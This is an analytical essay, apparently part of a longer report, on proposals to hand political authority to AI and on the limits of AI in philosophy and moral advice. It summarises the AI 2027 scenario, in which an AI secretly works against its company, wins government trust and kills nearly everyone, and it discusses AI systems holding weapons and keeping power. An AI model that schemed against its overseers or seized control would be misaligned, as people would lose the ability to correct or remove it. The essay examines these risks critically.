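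Politicians can cut a yearly dividend in a bad budget, as Alaska's governor did, while people who hold a stake as shares in their own names have a claim that a court can enforce. A national scheme of either kind does nothing for someone in Malawi whose employer replaces her with an American AI system. Partly for this reason, Yelizarova argues for a worldwide dividend in *The Missing Institution*. Plan A also promises other countries a share of the wealth, but in return they must follow rules that they have little part in writing.

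### Three endings

*AI 2027* describes a scenario that begins in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants that check with users before paying for anything. Within a few years, the leading company finds signs that its newest system is working against it, and a committee has to choose whether to carry on. In one ending, the committee carries on, and the AI systems win the government's trust, build a robot economy and then kill nearly everyone. In the other, the company switches to AI that it can understand and control. Humanity survives, but a handful of executives and officials end up with power over the whole world, and most people lose their influence.

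Plan A is an attempt to avoid both. In about 2040, once experts are very sure that the AI systems are fully aligned, people give the systems what Alexander calls the sovereignty layer of government and keep the policy layer. Presidents and party leaders still run things from day to day, while the AI systems control the nuclear missiles and refuse to comply if somebody attempts a coup or orders a launch for no reason.

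If AI systems left policy to people but prevented coups, the line between the two would be hard to draw. Suppose a president sends troops into a city after a disputed election. She calls it keeping order, and her opponents call it a coup. The AI systems would have to decide which it was, and nobody could have the power to overrule them, because a plotter could use that power too. The German jurist Carl Schmitt defined the sovereign in 1922 as whoever decides on the exception. By that definition the AI systems would be sovereign in everything, and people would go on making policy only because the systems allowed it.

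The handover in the scenario is also abrupt. Alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI systems in 2039, and the handover follows in 2040. Even if the experts were right, most voters would have little time to understand what they were giving up, let alone agree to it. International regulators would run the process, so a country that wanted to go more slowly might not be able to. The format makes this harder to judge, because a reader can't tell whether the writers want a quick handover or merely think nothing slower is feasible.

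### The dispute over handover

Kokotajlo distinguishes two kinds of handover. In a trust handoff, AI systems gain the power to ruin people, who rely on them not to use it. In a decision handoff, AI systems make decisions on their own, officially or in practice. Either can happen without the other. During Plan A's middle years, AI systems make many decisions inside data centres they cannot leave, so nobody has to trust them very far. After 2040, people still decide most policy but have to trust the AI systems completely.

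In October 2026 Alexander defended handover in an essay called "Against Against Handover". According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, Alexander distinguishes successionism from "handoverism", the view that people should keep putting their own interests first but may serve them best by putting aligned AI in control. His five versions of handoverism include "President Claude", "Night Watchman" and "God". In "God", people satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

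Supporters compare this to self-driving cars. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports their argument that once such cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive much less. But a passenger still chooses her destination, and accident figures can show whether the car gets her there more safely. An AI that chose humanity's goals could not be checked this way, because no comparable figures could show that it had chosen the right ones. Alexander would say that a fully aligned AI chooses the goals people would want on reflection, but that choice depends on how the AI works out what they would want, and different methods could give different answers.

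A man who builds AI at one of the large companies casually told the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo that humanity would end up ruled by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. He did not prefer this outcome, but he could see no other once superintelligence arrived, and he feared it less than everyone dying. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) objects that even the happy versions turn people into "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer direct. She cannot see what democracy would mean there, or when most of humanity would have consented. Parekh reports her estimate, based on conversations rather than a survey, that 30 to 40 per cent of people in AI safety outside the companies hold some form of the man's view, and that the share is higher among those in core roles inside the companies.

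Her point about consent is hard to answer. A referendum might help, but a permanent handover would also bind people who were too young to vote or not yet born. John Stuart Mill argued that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because they would give up the freedom that justified letting them choose. The same reasoning applies to any handover that people could not undo, however many of them voted for it.

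Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, had made a related complaint in a lecture at Harvard in October. He said that people in the industry silently agreed that machines would end up running society. They agreed because of a shared "intuition that it is inevitable" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026), he said, not because they thought it good. Ball published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (2026) and presented it as his own view, not his employer's.

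By late November the chief executives had joined the debate. Mills wrote that some employees at Anthropic thought humanity should hand authority to superintelligent systems, and listed remarks in which Amodei seemed to agree, such as one about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI. Amodei replied within hours. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reports Amodei's view that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Amodei distinguished letting AI govern from letting it finish a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Altman had already called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Amodei accused unnamed rivals of saying such things for commercial advantage while building similar products.

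Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that Amodei's writing and his colleagues' blunter statements make it reasonable to infer that he supports handover to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz found Amodei's denial consistent with his public statements over the years. Since OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers and staff, neither company's account of the other deserves much weight. Amodei's distinction between completing tasks and governing is real, but AI systems that complete enough tasks can end up governing. If they draft a country's budget, write the speeches for and against it and forecast its effects, they will have made most of the budget decision before anyone votes.

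Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, observes that people who reject handover seldom have another plan. He considers every alternative he has seen either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligence. OpenAI's Boaz Barak suggests using aligned AI systems to hold back misaligned ones while people stay in charge, but this requires a cap on the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz says that Barak does not know a good way to set one. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A company that kept such a limit alone would lose its lead to one that didn't. The limit needs something like Plan A's chip inspections, so on this point the opponents of handover need the first half of Plan A as much as its supporters do.

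### Handing control back

A handover of control to AI systems need not be permanent. People might put the systems in charge only because a race with a rival left no time for anything else. If the systems then negotiated a truce, the emergency would be over and they could return control. Cautious systems would have a further reason to return it if they understood people well enough to prevent a war but not well enough to decide how humanity should settle other planets. They could keep the peace while people took their time over such questions.

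Human government may also be safer than AI government in one respect, because nobody can copy a parliament and test arguments on it. A spy who stole a copy of a governing AI could run it thousands of times in simulation until he found an argument that fooled it.

The Roman republic gave dictators power for up to six months to deal with an emergency, and for about three centuries they gave it back. The Senate and the assemblies continued to exist in the meantime, so the dictators could return power to them. Then Julius Caesar, who had his own army, became dictator for life. An AI that controlled the weapons would also be able to keep power, and people would have to hope that it gave it up as the earlier dictators had.

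Keeping institutions open is not enough if the people in them forget how to govern. A minister who only reviews an AI's budgets may still ask sensible questions for years because she once wrote budgets herself, but her successor will never have written one. If officials serve for 40 years and start at a steady rate, half of those who had done the job unaided will have left within 20 years of the handover to AI. Longer lives would slow this loss, but an official who last wrote a budget 60 years ago would have little of the skill left.

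Reliance on AI may already be eroding doctors' skills on a small scale. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after four Polish clinics introduced an AI that spots growths during colonoscopies, the share of colonoscopies done without it in which doctors found a growth fell from about 28 to 22 per cent. The fall came within months, but the AI did not necessarily cause it, because the patients may have differed before and after. Airlines face a similar problem, and American regulators have urged them to let pilots fly by hand more often.

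Governments could do the same by letting people run a few cities or ministries without AI, accepting more mistakes there so that people don't lose the ability to govern. This would be hardest to defend when the AI was governing well, because residents of a human-run city might have a worse hospital than people in the next city.

### Parliaments, courts, markets and schools

How much these institutions would have to do depends on who makes the decisions. Suppose a growing city needs water, and the cheapest option is a reservoir that would flood a village of 300 people.

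**Humans decide with AI advice.** Parliament still matters because somebody has to weigh the village's interests against the city's. An AI can estimate what people would lose under each option, but it also chooses which options to present. If every party consults the same model, they will all overlook the same alternative, so parliament might fund rival advisers and have each criticize the other's plan. If the villagers sue, an AI can read the surveys and precedents, but a judge decides and gives reasons that the losing side can follow. Planners can still use water prices to judge how much people want more water, though once most income comes from a dividend, those prices partly reflect how much the government chose to pay. Schools may matter more than they do now, because voters need to be able to question the AI's advice rather than merely repeat it.

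**AI decides under human veto.** The AI plans the reservoir and starts building unless people object in time. People would miss most harmful decisions if the AI made far more than they could review. Suppose it makes a million decisions a day, ten of them seriously harmful, and 500 members of parliament each check two a day, chosen at random. They will find about one harmful decision every hundred days, and in that time about a thousand will take effect. Parliament would be more useful if it settled in advance which kinds of decision must wait for a vote, starting with irreversible ones such as flooding a valley. A veto also can't make the AI act, so the city could still run dry if the AI never proposed a reservoir.

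Courts would check whether the AI had kept within its limits and told parliament the truth. Consumers already have a sort of veto because they can refuse to buy, but this would have little effect on AI-run firms that sold mostly to one another, as in the gradual disempowerment scenario. Schools would have to train the people who review the AI's plans, and those people would first need experience designing projects such as reservoirs themselves.

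**If AI decides alone**, parliament could still tell it what people care about. The villagers might explain what their churchyard means to them, and a benevolent AI might move the dam, but it would not have to. Britain's monarch has not refused to sign a law passed by Parliament since 1708, and a human parliament could end up signing an AI's laws just as routinely. Courts could hold hearings, which people value even when they lose, but no judge could enforce a ruling against the AI. Markets would still be one way to share out lakeside houses, along with lotteries and taking turns. People could go to school because they liked learning, but a few would have to learn how to govern if anyone wanted to keep handback possible.

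Real countries would probably mix these arrangements. They might let AI run air traffic alone but only advise on changes to the constitution. Plan A uses another mixture, in which people make the decisions and AI can veto them.

Some optimists think people could go on governing much as they do now, but better. Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, has suggested that everyone could have an AI agent to bargain on their behalf. Many disputes go to officials because it would take too long for everybody affected to negotiate. If one neighbour would pay $100 to hold a loud party and the people next door would put up with it for $60, their agents could settle on $80 in a second, without involving the council. Under Krier's proposal, the state would still protect basic rights and enforce the bargains.

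The idea is attractive because it leaves many small decisions to the people they affect and depends on billions of agents rather than one ruler. But the agents can bargain only after it is settled in law whether the neighbours have a right to quiet. The host has to pay them if they do, but otherwise they have to pay him to stop, which poor neighbours may not be able to afford. So parliaments and courts would keep their most contentious work, deciding who starts with what. Each person would also have to trust an agent that negotiated far faster than she could follow.

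### What the law says about who decides

Few laws address this directly. Article 22 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation protects people from fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, unless a contract requires them, a law allows them or the person has agreed to them. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems, including some for courts and schools, so that people can override or stop them.

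Both laws require a person to take part in the process, but neither can ensure that the person's judgement has much effect. European regulators say that a token signature is not enough, but it will be difficult to tell a token signature from one that reflects real judgement when the official knows the machine is nearly always right.

Only a joint statement covers nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use them. Plan A might comply with the letter of that statement if a human still had to order a launch and the AI could only refuse. But a country that relies on nuclear weapons to deter attack needs its enemies to believe it would fire, and they might wonder whether its AI would let it.

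Most proposals for new rules are about safety, such as the shared standards that OpenAI wants. A suggestion from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, is more relevant to who makes decisions. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo wants AI companies to tell the government how much of their own research they have automated. A company could hand decisions over to AI without anyone voting on it, and these reports would at least let outsiders know.

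Constitutions generally assume that officials are human, but governments can easily get around this. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be his minister for public procurement. A decree made Rama responsible for it, so a human was still legally in charge.

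## What would be left for philosophers

As long as people keep some authority over AI, someone has to work out what they should use it for. Philosophers claim some skill at this, but their work covers three jobs that a superintelligence might affect very differently. The first is finding philosophical truths, such as whether a copied mind is the same person as the original. The second is helping people decide what to want, as a tutor does when she asks a student why he hopes to be rich. The third is speaking for people who must live with a decision. Someone speaking for the village that a reservoir would flood has to say what the villagers would lose, and answer to them for how well she says it.

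A superintelligence might do the first job far better than any human and still have no right to do the third, because an outsider does not become people's representative just by being right.

### Philosophy with a deadline

People have argued about justice since before Plato without settling the matter, and have meanwhile governed themselves by compromise. Bostrom thought superintelligence would end this arrangement, and in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) he called the new situation "philosophy with a deadline". Before people switch on a machine that will act on a goal, they have to choose the goal, or at least how the machine should find one, and they may be unable to correct a mistake afterwards.

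Bostrom wanted philosophers to postpone old problems such as free will and help make sure that humanity has competent successors to solve them. He thought the value of a discovery lies mostly in having it sooner. A mathematician who had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 2014, for example, would have given the world the result twelve years early. Since a superintelligence "would outperform the current cast of thinkers", someone who solves the problem of free will today also mainly gives the world an answer sooner.

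His advice assumes that philosophers can tell urgent problems from ones that can wait, which is often difficult. For example, whether a machine could be conscious is a very old kind of question about the mind, but anyone deciding whether to fill the galaxy with digital minds needs the answer first.

### The long reflection

Another response to a deadline is to extend it, and the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have suggested that humanity should first make itself safe from extinction and then take its time. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes the definition of this "long reflection" from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which describes a long period in which civilisation "dedicates itself to working out what is ultimately of value" before it does anything irreversible, such as spreading to the stars. Ord has proposed centuries or more, and MacAskill perhaps a million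 years. According to *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, supporters would put off both human enhancement and any large space settlement until the reflection was over.

Ord estimates that each year of delay puts about one part in five billion of the reachable universe permanently out of range. At that rate, waiting a million years would lose 0.02 per cent of it, which seems a small sacrifice to avoid a permanent mistake.

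The political harm could be much greater. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that ordinary changes in habits and technology add up within decades to something nobody can undo. Preventing them for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war, and living under it would change what people valued. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replies that Hanson has different values, since he does not much mind whether the future is good by present standards. That may explain why the idea does not appeal to him, but people with ordinary values should also worry about a government that lasts a million years.

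*The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* raises the separate concern that restricting physical progress could make people worse at moral thinking. If Europeans had stopped all new technology in 1400 to work out what mattered, they would have held the discussion without printed books. *Long reflection*, a reference article on the idea, also records a doubt about dividing the future into a stage for safety and a stage for everything else.

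A long reflection lasting centuries probably could not begin until after superintelligence, with AI systems keeping the peace. The AI 2040 scenario delays superintelligence by only ten years, and even that takes a treaty and inspectors in every data centre. The AI systems keeping the peace would also be the most persuasive participants in the discussion, so people might find it hard to reach their own conclusions.

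### Wei Dai's worry

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who did early work on cryptocurrency, fears that AI will advance technology faster than it advances philosophy. In an interview for Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy*, he discussed whether the wisdom of the leading AI systems will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. He thinks people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works. If so, engineers will know what to reward when they train a machine to do science, but not philosophy. Customers also pay more for working software than for sound philosophy.

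The gap could be dangerous even if nobody asks a machine to "solve ethics". Suppose a company offers to upload people's minds before philosophers know whether the process kills the customer. A government that allows this has in effect assumed that customers survive. If it is wrong, many people may die from a procedure they chose because they expected it to let them live for ever.

One reply draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought philosophers should clarify language rather than build theories. Language models are already good at clarifying prose, and companies have a strong incentive to make them better at it. On this view, philosophy would not fall far behind. But the upload company's customers might only learn from clearer language exactly what they don't know.

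### Why philosophy is hard to score

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, set out to improve AI at questions whose answers cannot be checked the way a computer checks a mathematical proof. They call a question *conceptual* if nobody has access to the true answer or an agreed method for finding it, but people can still make progress by arguing. For example, a company cannot reward a model for reaching the right view of free will, because nobody can say which view is right.

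Cooper and colleagues therefore scored arguments instead of conclusions. Two philosophers who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree that a particular objection to it misses the point. Their dataset contains 951 critiques of short arguments, which human experts rated from 0 to 1 on qualities such as strength, clarity and correctness, and then overall.

In one example, somebody claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because the premise only reports what she believes. A better critique points to the second premise, which makes a moral claim because it says that all her beliefs, including her moral ones, are true. Three experts gave the bad critique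 overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the good one between 0.95 and 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 gave the bad one 0.9.

Cooper and colleagues scored each model by checking whether it ranked pairs of critiques in the same order as the human rater. The loss for a wrong order is the difference between the two human ratings, so swapping critiques rated 1 and 0 gives a loss of 1, while swapping critiques rated 0.5 and 0.4 gives a loss of only 0.1. Random answers had an average loss of 0.173, and the best model, GPT-5, had 0.080.

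These results partly ease Dai's worry and partly support it. More capable models were generally better judges of arguments, which suggests that some philosophical skill comes with general ability. But letting a model reason at length, which had greatly improved results in mathematics, made little difference. It cut Claude Opus 4.1's loss from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, changes well within the margin of error. Cooper and colleagues guess that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it does not carry over to judging philosophical arguments. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may have narrowed or widened since.

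The scores also depend heavily on one person, Emery Cooper, who rated 946 of the 951 critiques. The ranking of models uses her ratings. If a model became a better philosopher than she is, it would lose points wherever it was right and she was wrong. Any test that relies on human judges has this limit, and it matters most for the systems that people would want to trust with hard questions.

### From imitating Dennett to advising readers

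Early tests measured whether a machine could pass for a philosopher. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Eric Schwitzgebel and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3 extra training on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten questions to Dennett and to the model, then asked people to pick Dennett's answer to each from a set of five, the other four written by the model. Experts on Dennett chose correctly 51 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 20 per cent, and ordinary participants did little better than chance. The result was impressive at the time, but a model can sound like Dennett without producing any idea he had not already published.

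In a later study, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column "The Ethicist". The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 Americans rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, and about equally nuanced.

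The model also used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may have worked in its favor. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* raises the same objection to an earlier study. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that such findings should be treated with caution, given how hard the dilemmas are. Readers can judge whether advice sounds kind more easily than whether it is right.

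In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), seventeen academics and clergy, along with business students and members of the public, compared Appiah's answers with GPT-4's without knowing which was which. The whole group preferred the model's advice 57 per cent of the time. The academics and clergy preferred it 55.5 per cent of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance. According to Penn Today, Appiah attributed the result to the model's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average".

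In a second experiment with 642 people, 72.6 per cent said in advance that they would rather have a human adviser. Of those who saw both pieces of advice with the sources marked, 53.2 per cent preferred the human's. Meincke and colleagues conclude that people lose much of their distrust once they see how good the advice is. But part of the drop may be due to the change of question, since the first group chose an adviser and the second judged which advice was more useful.

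Longer experience with AI may have the opposite effect on specialists. Ding (2025) followed 16 philosophy scholars and students for three years. They first resisted AI, then accepted it as a tool, and finally doubted whether it was capable of genuine philosophical thought.

The newest studies disagree about how well models reason about moral questions. The MoReBench benchmark scored models' answers to moral dilemmas against checklists written by philosophers, and the best models covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of the points. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think this comparison was unfair because the philosophers had written checklists while the models had written essays. When they asked models to write checklists too, three leading models covered 84 to 89 per cent of the philosophers' points. They also found that 44 per cent of the human checklists broke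 the benchmark's rule about generality, and that rewriting them raised the models' scores by an average of 18 points.

Zhu and Lazar are right about the mismatch, but one of their results suggests the new test is too easy. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, covered 81 per cent of the philosophers' points, although its essays had scored only 54. A long list of sensible considerations will include most of what anyone could think of. Deciding which consideration should outweigh the others is the difficult part, and Zhu and Lazar accept that their evidence on this is only partial.

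Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid part of the problem in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* by testing whether models can understand and apply a legal philosophy. Judges with different views about the sources of law can reach different verdicts from the same statutes. A test can check whether a model reasons as followers of a given school would, without settling which school is right. A model that passed would be useful to a law student, but a society choosing between the schools would also need reasons to prefer one.

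### Training a better philosopher

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, puts the odds at about 60 per cent that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He points out that philosophy needs no laboratory, so AI might do it very quickly. A mind a thousand times faster than a human one could get through ten thousand years of argument in ten years.

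One of his proposals is that human philosophers grade AI systems on their reasoning, the best of those systems grade the next generation, and so on. He thinks this could work because it is easier to recognise good philosophy, such as Derek Parfit's, than to produce it. Fin Moorhouse, who interviewed him for Forethought, doubted that repeated self-grading would work as well as it needs to. A small bias in the first human graders could pass to every later generation. If philosophers in 1700 had marked down any system whose conclusions struck them as weird, they might have trained it not to condemn slavery.

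The other proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is to build several superintelligences that reason in different ways, with some giving more weight to intuition and others to simplicity. Engineers would test them on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and trust the best performers on philosophy. This would weed out many bad habits of thought, but two systems could forecast equally well and still disagree about whether it is ever right to kill one person to save five. Bentham's Bulldog admits that reaching the right moral view may depend on starting with the right intuitions.

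### Moral deference

A machine might find the truth and still be unable to make people understand it. Suppose an AI tells a hospital's ethics committee that its rule for allocating kidneys is unjust. The argument runs to thousands of pages and nobody on the committee can follow it, but the AI's advice has been better than theirs in every earlier case they could judge afterwards. The committee would have to decide whether that record is reason enough to change the rule.

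The philosopher David Enoch has argued that people should defer to a more reliable judge when this makes them less likely to wrong somebody. If the committee is wrong in 30 cases out of a hundred and the AI in 10, a committee that insists on its own judgement because it wants to understand the decisions would make 20 more wrong ones, and patients would suffer the consequences.

Alison Hills thinks people should not only reach correct moral conclusions but also understand the reasons for them, so that they can explain their actions and work out what to do in new cases. If a committee merely obeyed a machine and refused a patient a kidney, it could offer the patient no reason except the machine's output. *Limitations of Computational Morality* quotes a related remark by Sven Nyholm, that it is easier to use AI to act as if one were more intelligent than to become more intelligent. Hills's point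 is a good reason not to defer to machines habitually, but it is weaker in a single case where a life is at stake, since most patients would probably care more about getting the kidney than about getting an explanation.

The harder problem is knowing that the AI is more reliable. Mathematicians can trust a proof they don't understand if a separate program has checked it. The committee has only its own opinion of how the earlier cases turned out, so the record shows that the AI is good at cases the committee can judge, and this case is not one of them. A software update can also change an AI's views, and those of anyone who defers to it, even when no one has discovered anything. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next.

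Mass deference to AI could also make collective judgement less reliable. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of judging an issue correctly, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all defer to a single AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, the majority will be right only 90 per cent of the time, even though each person is right more often than before. Real people do not judge independently, and whole societies have agreed on terrible things, but a population that defers to one model gives up whatever independence it had.

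Deference also has a political side. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from one ethicist's verdicts. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so a doctor who followed the program was following that one ethicist. A superintelligence could represent every side of a disagreement, but somebody would still have to decide which to act on. People whose side is not chosen can reasonably ask who decided and whether they had a say, even if the answer was correct.

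### Philosophers inside AI companies

Some philosophers already work on the values of AI systems. Amanda Askell, who wrote her doctorate on the ethics of infinite populations, leads Anthropic's work on Claude's character and was the main writer of its constitution. Iason Gabriel studies the ethics of AI assistants at Google DeepMind. Steinbauer (2026), in *News*, a column in the magazine Philosophy Now, reports growing demand for philosophers in ethics, reasoning and AI safety. Steinbauer also reports that American philosophy graduates had an unemployment rate of 5.1 per cent in 2024, against 7 per cent for computer science graduates. But most philosophy graduates never work as philosophers, so hiring by AI companies can explain very little of that difference.

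This is high-impact philosophy in Bostrom's sense. A sentence in a constitution can affect how a model answers millions of people, including many who will never read a book of ethics, so the philosophers who write it are doing the second job on a very large scale. But the people affected did not choose these philosophers and cannot dismiss them, so their work should not also count as the third job, however conscientiously they do it.

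*Is there a philosopher in the house?* (Boles, 2026) describes a Harvard panel in September 2026 where two people from the industry discussed what AI would need to outmatch humans. Jackson Kernion, who leads the human feedback programme at Anthropic, did not think the human mind was different in kind from a monkey's or a reptile's. He thought AI would first need a longer memory, because a language model is "born anew" in each conversation, whereas he brings all his past experience to each one. Ken Archer of Microsoft saw a deeper difference between humans and AI, and appealed to Martin Heidegger's idea of "thrownness", the experience of finding oneself in a world that was already there.

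Engineers could probably supply the memory. Archer's point is harder to assess, since an AI system also starts in a world it didn't choose, with a language it inherited. The point seems most relevant to speaking for others. A villager who argues against the reservoir will lose her own house if she argues badly, which gives her neighbours some reason to trust her. An AI advocate might know the law much better, but it would lose nothing by arguing badly.

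### The three jobs in three futures

If people enjoy plenty and still direct the world, AI may make most of the discoveries. Human philosophers would have to learn the results and test them, much as mathematicians now face proofs that nobody understands. Clay and Ontiveros, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, expect AI's effect on philosophy to be comparable to that of writing. Some philosophers would miss making the discoveries themselves. A commenter at Leiter Reports (2026) suggests that philosophers may value understanding something through their own effort more than any gain in efficiency. They could still make that effort, because people would not understand an argument just because a machine did.

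Philosophers could be busier than they are now, helping people decide what to want. Voters would be choosing among futures that no earlier generation had to consider, such as merging with machines, and philosophy teachers could help them notice when an AI adviser had framed the choice for them. Speaking for those affected would be the job of elected representatives and of people like the villagers themselves. Philosophers have no special right to that job, but they could train the people who do it.

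If AI directs the plenty, its answers to moral questions will govern everyone's life. Answering those questions will therefore matter more than ever, but people will have almost no part in it. Human philosophers could still help individuals decide how to live. They could also keep studying the AI's reasoning, which would be valuable if people ever wanted to take back control. Representatives could petition the AI, which might listen carefully if it were benevolent. Adelstein and Moorhouse discussed giving an AI a mandate by electing it. An election would give it a better claim to speak for people than its intelligence could, provided voters could later remove it.

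If humans were replaced, their successors might go on doing philosophy, and might do it brilliantly, but there would be no humans left to advise. The third job would matter most just before that happened, when somebody would have to speak for the people about to be replaced.
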